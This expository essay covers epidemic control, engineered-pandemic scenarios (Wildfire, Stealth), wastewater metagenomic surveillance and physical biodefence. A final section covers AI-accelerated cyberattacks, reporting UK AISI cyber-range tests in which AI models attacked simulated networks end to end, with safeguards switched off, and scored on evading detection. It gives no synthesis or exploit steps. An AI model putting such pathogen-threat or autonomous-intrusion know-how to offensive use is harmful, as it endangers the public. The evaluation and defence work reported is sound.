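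The estimates in the last row come from Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*. They divided R₀ into 0.9 infections per case from people who did not yet have symptoms, 0.8 from people who did, 0.2 from contaminated surroundings and 0.1 from people who never had symptoms. Spread before symptoms was almost enough to sustain an epidemic on its own. Their R₀ is lower than most because they found a generation time of only five days, and a shorter generation time implies a lower R₀ for the same growth in cases. It also means more spread before symptoms, which appeared after 5.5 days on average. The two effects largely cancel, so the fifth row is close to the second.

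Fraser co-authored that study, which used his earlier equations, but other groups reached similar conclusions. In *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) attributed more than half of all transmission to people who had no symptoms at the time, and concluded that isolating the sick would not control the disease. Most of this spread probably came from people who fell ill later. In *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies published up to July 2021 and found that people who never developed symptoms infected their contacts only about a third as often as people with symptoms did.

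*Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan* gives more direct evidence of when COVID-19 spreads. Of the 1,818 people who first met a patient before the sixth day of the patient's illness, 18 became ill, compared with none of the 852 who first met one later. With SARS, the risk stayed low until after the fifth day. Admitting patients to hospital a week into their illness could therefore still prevent most SARS transmission, but would have been too late for COVID-19.

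By the Taiwanese figures, tracing and quarantining everyone who met a patient in the first days would confine about 100 people for each one who became ill. Each uninfected contact is a false alarm, which is much less harmful than a false missile warning but very common.

### Hidden cases and the detection of outbreaks

Spread before symptoms also makes it harder to recognise that an outbreak is dangerous. Most introductions of a disease die out by chance, even when R₀ is somewhat above 1. In simple models, the chance of a major outbreak is about 1 − (1/R₀)^I, where I is the number of people currently infected, including those without symptoms.

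*Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2016) tested how much infected people without symptoms affect forecasts. The researchers simulated Ebola outbreaks, stopped each at the fourth death, and estimated the chance of a major epidemic from a perfect record of symptoms and deaths. When the estimate was between 50% and 60%, the true chance could be anywhere from 23% to 83%. Better statistics can't remove this uncertainty, but widespread testing of people without symptoms can reduce it.

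Early outbreak data can be misleading, as they were in South Korea's first weeks of COVID-19. *Reproductive number of coronavirus* (2020), a review by Billah, Miah and Khan, lists two studies that used Korean data up to 10 and 17 February 2020 and put the reproduction number at around 0.5, which would mean that the outbreak was dying out. But on 29 February the country reported 909 new cases.

### How countries stopped SARS

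SARS began in southern China in mid-November 2002 and spread abroad in late February 2003, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2004). WHO issued a global alert on 15 March. If that date counts as recognition, the detection lag was about four months. Nobody yet knew the cause and no laboratory test existed, but health workers could act on symptoms alone.

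Health authorities isolated SARS patients, traced and quarantined contacts, and tightened infection control in hospitals. The last known patient went into isolation in Taiwan on 15 June, three months after WHO's alert, as CIDRAP News reported in *WHO says SARS is contained worldwide* (2003). WHO then waited 20 days without a new case, longer than the maximum incubation period of 16 days given in *Epidemiology of the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome*. On 5 July it announced that all known chains of transmission had ended.

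The margin was smaller than the formula indicates. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) traced Taiwan's outbreak to a lapse in infection control at a single hospital. SARS returned in spring 2004, when a laboratory researcher in Beijing fell ill. Nine people caught it before health workers stopped the spread again, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*.

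The containment of SARS fits the model but does not test it independently, because Fraser and colleagues took their estimates from the same epidemic after it had ended. Countries also used several measures together, so the containment does not prove that isolation alone would have been enough. COVID-19 was a better test. In March 2020, Ferretti and colleagues wrote that isolating people with symptoms was highly unlikely to contain it, and no country is known to have contained it by that measure alone.

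### How some countries suppressed COVID-19

Several countries nevertheless kept COVID-19 at very low levels for long periods. China reported fewer than 150 new cases a day from 2 March to 22 April 2020, down from thousands a day at the peak. South Korea had eight new cases on 23 April.

These countries reduced spread from people who did not know they were infected. China locked down Wuhan, where the epidemic began, and restricted movement elsewhere. A phone app gave people a green, amber or red code, which they needed to enter public places or use public transport. South Korea relied more on mass testing and contact tracing, which its population largely accepted. Singapore also used police investigators to trace contacts, and by 5 March 2020 it had linked 75 of its 92 locally infected cases to a known patient or place. Australia and New Zealand combined lockdowns with closed borders and compulsory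 quarantine for the travellers they let in, so few new cases arrived to restart the spread.

Lockdowns, distancing and masks are system-wide measures. They reduce transmission whether or not the infected person has symptoms, and they make isolation easier to rely on. Suppose they cut all transmission by a share d. Then

R = R₀(1 − d)[1 − ε(1 − θ)]

For COVID-19, with an R₀ of 2.8 and 44% of transmission occurring before symptoms (θ = 0.44), measures applied to everyone must cut transmission (d) by more than 64% if nobody isolates the sick. The threshold falls to about 50% if isolation is half effective and to 28% if it is 90% effective. Isolation can therefore spare everyone else much of the disruption, even though it could never stop the epidemic by itself. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* likewise found that isolation and tracing can control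 new outbreaks if masks and distancing also lower the reproduction number, isolation is fast and most people comply.

Without such restrictions, tracing had to be very fast to bring R below 1. One of the strategies collected in *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* did this on its own, but only by tracing 90% of contacts within half a day and quarantining them with 90% effectiveness. Ferretti and colleagues thought tracing by hand was too slow and proposed a phone app that would warn contacts immediately. Such an app detects a meeting only if both people use it, so if a random 60% of the population uses it, it can detect at most 36% of meetings. In practice, voluntary apps had a limited impact on transmission, according to *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*.

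Suppression also had to continue while most people remained susceptible, because the reproduction number would rise again once restrictions ended. It could delay infections until a vaccine was available, but a more transmissible variant could spread despite measures that had worked before. Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China all eventually gave up elimination, with China the last to do so in December 2022.

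### What the simple model leaves out

One disease can be much harder to control than another with the same R₀ and θ. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes the other factors that matter, drawing on discussions among epidemic modellers from ten countries. It does not estimate how much each factor contributes, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a replacement for the formula.

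The formula already accounts for compliance, since ε depends largely on what people do. People take more care to avoid a disease they fear, such as Ebola, than one that seems mild. Some can't afford to stay at home, and a government may have to replace their lost income. Stigma can also keep people from seeking care, as it did in the mpox epidemic that began in 2022. A single value of ε for a whole country hides these differences, and an outbreak can persist among people who are less able to isolate or see a doctor.

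The value of ε falls once there are more cases than health services can isolate individually, so an outbreak can become uncontrollable even if the virus does not change. Poorer countries have fewer staff and tests, so they reach this limit sooner. A disease that a rich country could contain may spread in a poor one and then return to the rich one.

Where and when an outbreak begins also matters. Diseases tend to spread faster in cities, but patients there can often reach a doctor sooner. In winter, a new respiratory disease may be hard to tell from the usual ones.

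The model also averages over infected people, although a small share of them often causes most of the later infections. Fraser and colleagues had noted this for SARS, and thought that isolating those few patients early would have changed the epidemic dramatically. Contact tracers can use this pattern by working backwards from a patient to the source of their infection, since that person or event has probably infected others too.

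θ, the share of infections that come from people without symptoms, can change as viruses evolve and people change their behaviour. If more of the sick stay at home, fewer infections come from people with symptoms, so a rising θ can be a sign that isolation is working. Tests can identify infected people without symptoms, which lets health workers isolate them too and lowers the share of transmission that isolation can't prevent.

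Whether an outbreak is controllable also depends on the goal. Thompson and colleagues' 2026 review gives three examples: eliminating the disease within a country's borders, keeping R below 1, and keeping only severe cases below some threshold, such as the number hospitals can treat. The formula applies to the second goal, but hospitals can still be overwhelmed when R is below 1, because people infected earlier continue to fall ill. New Zealand met the goal of elimination for COVID-19 in 2020 and Britain did not, but vaccination has arguably brought severe illness down to a manageable level in both countries.

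## Engineered pandemics that spread too fast or too quietly

COVID-19 escaped control because people passed it on before they felt ill, but it killed only a small share of those it infected. By the end of 2022 it had reached most people in the world and had directly or indirectly killed perhaps 20 million, about 0.25% of the world's population. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) examines what could happen if somebody built a far more lethal disease and released it deliberately.

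In the *Wildfire* scenario, doctors recognise a lethal pandemic almost at once, but it spreads before anyone can make and deliver a vaccine. In the *Stealth* scenario, a pathogen infects most people with mild symptoms or none, then makes them seriously ill years later. The time for a response runs out before anyone detects the threat, because the early infections give doctors no reason to look for a new disease.

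*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses almost the same division, into "fast" and "silent" scenarios. It adds a third, in which the agent multiplies and persists in the environment, as mirror bacteria (hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules) might.

### Wildfire and the pace of vaccination

Gopal and colleagues define a Wildfire agent as one that kills more than 20% of the people who fall ill and has an R₀ above 5.5, the top of their likely range for the Omicron variant of COVID-19. They set the thresholds this high because most people can stay at home only while essential workers provide food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of those workers die, or refuse to risk infecting their families, households run short and people go out to look for supplies, which spreads the disease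 further. Fear alone could cause these shortages, even while cases were falling.

The measures that slowed COVID-19 would probably not stop such an agent. Bringing an R₀ of 5.5 below 1 requires cutting transmission by about 82%. Gopal and colleagues cite estimates that typical restrictions together cut it by 62% to 77%, which would leave each case infecting between 1.3 and 2.1 others. People might take much more care with a disease that killed one patient in five, though, so the reduction could be larger.

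Vaccines would come too late at any speed yet achieved.

| Event | Days after scientists sequenced the virus |
|---|---|
| Omicron had infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans | 100 |
| US goal for making a new vaccine widely available to residents | 130 |
| COVID-19 vaccines had reached a billion people | 586 |

A country that met the American goal would still have been a month too late for most of an Omicron-sized wave. No country has yet met the goal for a new disease, and a billion people is only about an eighth of the world. All three figures start when scientists sequence the virus, so they leave out the time it spreads before then.

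Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within three days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials, approval, manufacturing and delivery took up nearly all of the 586 days. Gopal and colleagues argue that millions would have died even if every COVID-19 vaccine and drug had already had approval when the pandemic began, because factories and distributors could not have kept up.

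Omicron is an imperfect guide to a Wildfire agent. It spread through populations where many people already had some immunity, so a wholly new disease might spread faster. But Omicron also seemed milder than earlier variants, and many people took few precautions against it. An attacker could also release a Wildfire agent in several travel hubs at once, leaving no single outbreak to contain.

If a vaccine were the only possible response, Wildfire would have to be prevented. But Gopal and colleagues think a country could hold out by protecting its essential workers so well that everyone else could stay at home. The response would then take as long as delivering equipment from a warehouse, which could be days if the equipment was already stocked there.

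### Finding an infection that makes nobody ill

Laboratories rarely sequence samples from patients with colds, so a Stealth agent could pass for an ordinary infection for years. Standard genetic tests don't help because each one detects only a pathogen chosen in advance. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample.

Technicians collect a day's sewage from a treatment plant, or pool nasal swabs from many people, and extract the genetic material. A machine sequences millions or billions of short fragments. Software compares the resulting sequences, called reads, with databases of known organisms and flags unusual reads for a person to examine.

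A new agent may match nothing in the databases, or may resemble something harmless. Gopal and colleagues therefore propose searching for genetic fragments that are becoming more common. Any disease that spreads around the world must become more common at a roughly exponential rate, and so must the fragments of its genome. A network that records every fragment and flags those that keep increasing at many sites can work without prior information about what the disease is or does. An attacker might design an agent to evade a list of suspicious sequences, but the agent could not spread worldwide without its fragments increasing in this way.

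The formula for warning time shows what such a network would gain. Suppose that infections double every five days, that the limit is half the population, and that s is the share of people infected at detection:

warning time = 5 days × log2(0.5 / s)

| Share infected when technicians take the sample | Days until half are infected | Days left if the result takes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 21 |
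| 0.1% | 45 | 38 |
| 0.01% | 61 | 54 |

These figures assume steady doubling. The model researchers used for computer worms, which accounts for spread slowing as an outbreak grows, gives about 50 days from 0.1% and 33 days from 1%.

Each tenfold improvement in sensitivity allows detection about 17 days earlier. But detection when 0.1% of the population is infected still comes late in the outbreak. In a country of 340 million people, the outbreak takes 92 days to grow from a single case to that level, two-thirds of the time it takes to infect half the population.

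Searching for growth also takes time. Analysts who want to see the signal increase eightfold before raising the alarm must wait three doublings, or 15 of the 45 days. They could act sooner on weaker evidence, but they would raise more false alarms.

Forty-five days is much too short for a vaccine, but it could be enough to hand out stockpiled respirators, test travellers and move work and school out of shared rooms, if people agreed to do these things. In a Stealth pandemic, Gopal and colleagues expect at least a year before the delayed effects of infection appear, which gives researchers time to look for a treatment. A treatment might still prevent most deaths after the chance to prevent most infections has passed, but there is no guarantee that one can be found.

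### What the pilots can detect

The largest public American effort is CASPER, a network of laboratories that sequences city wastewater. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. Those sites serve 13 million people, just under 4% of the US population. The network's results followed the known rise and fall of COVID-19 and influenza.

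CASPER has also detected a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people, according to SecureBio (2026), a non-profit group in the network. One detection does not show how sensitive the network usually is, because nobody knows how many other cases it missed. The network's best time from taking a sample to telling a health department was seven days, in March 2026. SecureBio thinks it can reach five days, or three with a lot more money. SecureBio's swab programme in Boston had also collected over 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

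The cost of detection is hard to estimate because human viruses make up only about one in 10,000 of the sequences in CASPER's wastewater. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined older sequencing data with infection rates to estimate how much sequencing a site would need, counting a virus as detected after 100 reads. To detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 by the time 1% of people had caught it, a site would have to spend between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year, depending on which of three earlier studies its results matched. Detecting it at 0.01% would take between about $2 million and more than $1 billion a year. If infections double every five days, as in the earlier example, detection at 0.01% would come 33 days sooner than at 1%.

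The wide range probably reflects differences between sewers and between laboratory methods, so better methods might greatly reduce the cost. Enriching the sample for a chosen panel of viruses made detection at 0.01% at least 24 times cheaper. However, Grimm and colleagues warn that enrichment may make a system less sensitive to unexpected viruses, which would include a Stealth agent.

The company Biobot Analytics used an enrichment panel during the 2026 football World Cup. Matus and Harrison (2026), in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, report that the panel covered more than 3,000 viruses and that the company's 14 sites served about 14 million people. The panel is far broader than an ordinary test, but it still targets a list of viruses.

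Viruses may be cheaper to detect in aircraft wastewater than in city wastewater, because aircraft waste spends little time in sewers full of bacteria. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports that in samples from Boston, human viruses were typically about 13 times as concentrated in aircraft wastewater as in the city's. If one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, detecting it in a city sample takes about $1,000 of sequencing, but it would take about $75 in a sample 13 times as concentrated. However, the comparison rests on four days of samples from one airport. Aircraft samples also contain waste from far fewer people, so they may miss a rare infection.

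A national system would have to be much larger than the pilots. Patel and colleagues recommend sequencing 145 billion reads of wastewater a day from ten international airports, plus swabs from 10,000 volunteers. At that rate, the airports would take under three weeks to produce as much data as CASPER did in two years. A 2025 proposal from IFP, an American think tank, would cost up to $100 million a year. That includes $44 million for swabs at 20 airports, which IFP expects to reveal a new respiratory disease before it has infected 0.015% of air travellers. Another $10 million would pay for monitoring aircraft waste at six airports, which IFP expects to reveal the disease before it has infected 0.04%. If travellers were no more likely than anyone else to be infected, detection at those levels would leave 58 and 51 days respectively in the five-day example. Travellers would probably be infected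 earlier, which would leave more time. But the sensitivities come from simulations, and no airport has shown them in practice.

It is uncertain whether the United States will build such a system. NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist* reported that Biothreat Radar, the government's planned detection system, did not seem to exist yet, although the health secretary had cited it as an example of what his department could do. The CDC, the federal public health agency, asked for money for it again in its 2027 budget request, including funds for metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry.

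### When the alarm sounds and nobody is ill

A sequencing machine can produce a signal within a day or two, but the detection lag lasts until someone recognises the signal as a threat. In 2025, a contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus together with what looked like synthetic genetic material, and reported that it could not rule out something malicious. The report reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. It was full of technical terms and did not explain how the sample had been collected. Experts needed several days to work out that the material was laboratory contamination. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (Center for Health Security, 2026), which describes the case, argues that officials have no standard way to decide whether such a result should worry them or what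 to do about it.

Health departments in Biobot's programme had the same difficulty. The company told them about worrying results in under 12 hours on average, and they then asked what a positive result meant and how sure they should be. In one unusual case, Biobot found rubella in wastewater. The amount stayed flat from week to week, whereas an outbreak would grow or fade, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines and research. Biobot concluded that the rubella most likely came from a local research facility. It couldn't confirm this with a second kind of test because nobody had validated one for rubella in wastewater.

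Such incidents make the next alarm easier to dismiss. The Center for Health Security gives the example of BioWatch, an American programme for detecting biological attacks, which lost the trust of state and local officials because of its false positives. As with missile warnings, if real attacks are rare enough, most alarms will be false no matter how good the sensors are.

Politicians would also find it hard to act on a true alarm. They would have to order costly and divisive restrictions before anyone was in hospital or had died, to prevent an illness that might not appear until they had left office. Gopal and colleagues think elected representatives are among the least likely people to act in that position. The same pattern of "early warning, late response" delayed help in the famines, though a famine at least has visible victims.

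The evidence could be stronger than that suggests. Gopal and colleagues expect experts to agree almost immediately if the genome shows that somebody built the agent to cause harm, but they expect no consensus if the agent looks nearly natural. To shorten the argument, they want governments to recruit respected scientists and doctors beforehand to give a public assessment within days. These experts would then find infected people and examine them for early signs of the damage they expect from the genome.

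Officials can respond in stages as evidence of an outbreak grows. Taking more swabs at airports, developing a test for the new sequence and checking the respirator stockpile are worth doing on weak evidence, like starting bomber engines on a doubtful missile warning. Closing schools needs much better evidence. If officials agree in advance on these steps and the level of evidence each one requires, they save some of the days they would otherwise spend deciding who is in charge.

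### Respirators, ventilation and germicidal light

Some people would think the warning was a plot, or would tire of precautions against an illness they couldn't see, however persuasive the experts were. Physical protection built into the places they use can work for them too.

Respirators are only partly a defence in place, because a government or employer can buy them years ahead but people still have to recognise the threat and put them on. They suit a Wildfire pandemic, where the danger is obvious. In a Stealth pandemic, they would go unused until someone raised the alarm, and many people would refuse to wear them afterwards.

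Ordinary N95 masks should block 95% of particles, but Gopal and colleagues cite measurements of 79% to 90% for coronavirus particles when people wear the masks correctly, and 57% to 86% when they wear them loosely. The upper end of those ranges exceeds the 82% cut in transmission needed to control a disease with an R₀ of 5.5, but only if everyone wore a mask whenever they could infect someone, and nobody does so at home. An essential worker who meets hundreds of people a week also needs far better protection than the average person, and must trust it enough to go to work. Gopal and colleagues therefore call for equipment that supplies air as clean as a high-grade (HEPA) filter does, which cuts the risk of infection nearly 10,000-fold. Powered respirators already achieve this, but they are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. The target price is about $200.

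Patel and colleagues would accept less, and recommend stockpiling reusable rubber half-masks for the vital workforce that filter the air people breathe out as well as in. If each mask lets a tenth of the virus through in either direction, only about a hundredth passes between two people who both wear one. Gopal and colleagues doubt that such masks protect most users even tenfold, because each person needs a fitting and governments cannot fit millions of workers quickly. Patel and colleagues deliberately assumed that officials would act quickly and the public would widely comply, so their estimate is nearer to the best case. Employers could do the fitting before an emergency, which would remove much of the disagreement. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes rules requiring federal agencies and recipients of federal preparedness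 money to keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee.

Unlike respirators, cleaner indoor air is fully a defence in place. Patel and colleagues want every vital workplace to have air cleaning equal to 2.5 air changes an hour. In a well-mixed room that already has one change an hour, this would cut the amount of virus in the air by about 71%. The added cleaning would do less for two people talking face to face.

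Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates living skin or eyes, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Gopal and colleagues report that levels already considered safe in North American workplaces can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses within a minute, which is equivalent to about 138 air changes an hour.

Results in real buildings are much more modest. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, a randomised trial in homes for older people, recorded 596 infections. Its main comparison, within each study cycle, found no significant difference, but an analysis across all cycles found 12.2% fewer infections with the lamps. Even if transmission fell by that much everywhere, an R₀ of 5.5 would drop only to 4.8.

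The lamps in that trial were in common spaces, and residents could still catch infections in their own rooms. Similarly, ultraviolet lamps installed in schools in the 1940s helped to suppress tuberculosis, but worked much less well where children rode to school in buses without them. Like filters on computer networks, a fast-acting defence against infection fails if it leaves enough routes open.

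*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of far-UVC lamps in 12 Danish care homes. One home had lamps in residents' rooms and common rooms, and another had them only in common rooms. Because so few homes had lamps and the homes were not randomly assigned, the results can help researchers decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile but cannot establish how well the lamps work. One of the researchers also works for the company UV Medico.

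Filters and lamps are a decentralised defence, because building owners can install them without waiting for a government or for one another. Owners also have a reason to install them in years without a pandemic. Gopal and colleagues estimate that infectious disease costs American employers $300 billion a year in lost productivity. But that reason depends on evidence that the equipment prevents colds and influenza, and a 12% reduction may not persuade many owners.

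### How likely such agents are

Gopal and colleagues put the chance of a natural Wildfire pandemic between negligible and 0.1% a year, and know of no natural disease that meets their definition of Stealth. They put the chance of a deliberate Wildfire release much higher, at a low single-digit to low double-digit percentage a year. This higher estimate applies only if the genetic blueprint of such an agent and DNA from suppliers that don't screen their orders are both widely available.

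Most of the disagreement is about how likely those conditions are to hold. Suppose the chance of a release would be 10% a year if both held. Someone who sees a 1% chance that both hold in a given year would put the annual risk at 0.1%, while someone who is certain that both will soon hold would put it at 10%.

There are good reasons to agree with the sceptics that these agents would be hard to make. The properties that make them frightening rarely occur together in nature, and may be hard to combine. Someone would also have to make a computer design work in a laboratory, which takes practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s killed nobody. The makers of a Stealth agent would have to wait years to be sure it worked, because its effect takes years to appear.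 Either kind of agent would eventually reach the attackers' own families and country.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union tried to make a weapon from a contagious disease that would have devastated its own population too. Past failures are also weak evidence of what people with better tools could do. Gopal and colleagues expect scientists trying to understand pandemics to eventually learn how to create them, and to publish what they learn.

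Their prediction that society would collapse has less support than their comparison of vaccine timelines, because it depends on how many essential workers would stay home, which they list as an open question. One of them, Kevin Esvelt, co-founded SecureBio, so he has both expert knowledge of sequencing and an interest in governments paying for it.

Defences that also work against ordinary diseases can be bought before these questions are settled. Wastewater sequencing already detects measles, and cleaner air should reduce influenza. A stockpile of powered respirators is harder to justify without a fairly high estimate of the risk, because it would do little in an ordinary year.

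### Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender

AI has lowered one of the barriers that sceptics point to, the shortage of expert advice. For one test, 57 virologists wrote 322 questions requiring highly advanced skills in their field. IFP reported in 2025 that leading models outperformed the vast majority of experts on it, and models have improved considerably since. The test measures knowledge, but it does not show how much sooner an attacker could complete the laboratory work, where practical failures tend to happen.

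Some people appear to be trying to misuse the models. Matus and Harrison point to reports by the AI company Anthropic, including one from September 2026, about biological threats that it detected among its users and stopped. Such reports cannot show how far those users would have got, or how many others went unnoticed. An attacker still needs physical material, which gives suppliers and customs officers a chance to intervene. In the United States, that chance is smaller than it could be because border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it (Atanda, 2026, *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*).

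The clearest gain for defenders so far is in detection. The growing volume of data had threatened to overwhelm SecureBio's human reviewers. SecureBio now gives flagged sequencing reads to leading AI models, along with search tools and written criteria. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80%. The effect on warning time is smaller, because much of the seven days is spent collecting, transporting and sequencing the samples.

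AI can speed up vaccination less than its progress in biology might suggest. Designing the COVID-19 vaccines took at most three of the 586 days needed to reach a billion people with them, so a model that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved about half of one per cent of that time. Such a model could save much more time against an unfamiliar pathogen, since the designers of 2020 could draw on years of research into related coronaviruses. But to beat a Wildfire pandemic, AI would also have to shorten trials, manufacturing and delivery. An attacker doesn't need to run trials, or to mass-produce an agent that copies itself, so if AI speeds up only research, and does so for everyone, attackers gain more than defenders.

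That imbalance is smaller for a Stealth pandemic, because research would be a much larger part of the delay. Once sequencing had revealed the agent, scientists would have a year or more to find a treatment before people fell seriously ill. Making research ten times faster could allow them to find one in time, though it would hardly change the date of a Wildfire vaccine.

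## Software attacks speeded up by AI

AI can probably speed up an attack on software more than an attack with a pathogen, because nearly all of a software attacker's work takes place on a computer, while a pathogen has to be grown in a laboratory. Defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair flaws, but a repair protects a machine only after someone installs it, and many organisations still take weeks to do that.

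### How long each step takes

Before most users are safe from a flaw in a program, someone has to find it and disclose it to the maker, the maker has to release a patch, and each owner then has to install the patch. Attackers may begin to exploit the flaw at any point in this process. Once inside one machine, they usually try to spread through its network until the owner detects and removes them.

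Different organisations time different parts of this sequence. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises what Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found in its own break-in investigations. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws listed in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. CyberScoop reported the results for 2025. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the more than one billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon.

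| Measure | Earlier | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch release to first exploitation | 63 days after the patch (2018–19) | 7 days before the patch | Mean, exploited flaws tracked by Mandiant |
| Detection of a flaw to full repair | 32 days (2024) | 43 days | Median, CISA catalogue, Verizon |
| Share still unrepaired 28 days after CISA lists the flaw | 27% (2024) | 35% | CISA catalogue, Qualys records |
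| Break-in to hand-over to a second criminal group | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Median, Mandiant cases |
| Break-in to detection | 11 days (2024) | 14 days | Median, Mandiant cases |

The exploitation figure is a mean over only the flaws that attackers went on to use, and most published flaws are never exploited. A few flaws exploited in secret for months can also pull the mean below zero, even when attackers exploit many others only after a patch exists.

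Adding those 7 days to Verizon's 43 would not show that attackers have 50 days to use a typical flaw, because the two figures cover different flaws and different organisations, and one is a mean while the other is a median. The negative figure does imply that for many exploited flaws, no speed of patching could have protected the first victims, so for them the threat was prevent-only. Quick patching could still have protected later victims.

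Verizon's figure of 43 days is the time an organisation takes to deal with a flaw fully. Abbasi gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, the same as before. The gap probably comes from a minority of neglected machines that stay unpatched long after most of the others are fixed.

Nobody can time the earliest stage well, because attackers don't announce the flaws they find. Even when someone reports a flaw to the software's maker, the maker needs time to write a patch. Microsoft took 54 days to patch the flaw that the Slammer worm later used.

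Attackers now move much faster once they have broken in. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first machine to another, and its average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 minutes in 2024. Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds measures how quickly one criminal group passes access to another. Some groups specialise in breaking in, then leave a second group to steal data or demand a ransom. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over. None of this requires AI, but a company that once had most of a working day between a minor alarm and the arrival of a more dangerous intruder has lost that time. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

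Detection has recently become slower. According to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, the median time to detect an intruder fell from 146 days in 2015 to 11, then rose to 14 in 2025. Kutscher thinks attackers are getting better at evading defences. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers. These figures exclude the time needed to evict the intruder. Some spying software survives restarts and ordinary clean-ups. One kind stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, and an organisation that keeps its logs for only 90 days can't find out how such an intruder got in.

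Ransomware groups have also started destroying backups. An owner with good backups can tolerate encrypted files for a few days, but without backups the damage may be permanent as soon as the files are encrypted. This shortens the time available to respond, even if the attackers work no faster.

### What the UK's tests found

Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became a direct result of AI. Since then, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a steep rise in what models can do without human help. It tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

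AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. No model had finished it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten.

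AISI had left a weak route in those ranges for the models to find. Its next range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI spent five months building and securing it, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. OpenAI's newest models solved it the first time AISI used it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs in the table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

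| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

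The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no people watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold, though they still had no login details. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, which leaves fewer ways in but also less to search through.

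The attack therefore takes roughly 15.4 hours when nobody interferes. A security team that noticed it within an hour would have had about 14 hours to respond, which is a long time for people who are on duty and know what to do. A company that noticed it after 14 days, Mandiant's median, would have done so about two weeks after it ended.

Much depends on whether AI attackers are easy to notice, and so far they seem to be. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular gave that model 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% on evading detection and Sol scored 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's result for the same model. The accidental head start may explain part of the difference, and the two testers may define "hardened" differently.

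### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about its ability to do each.

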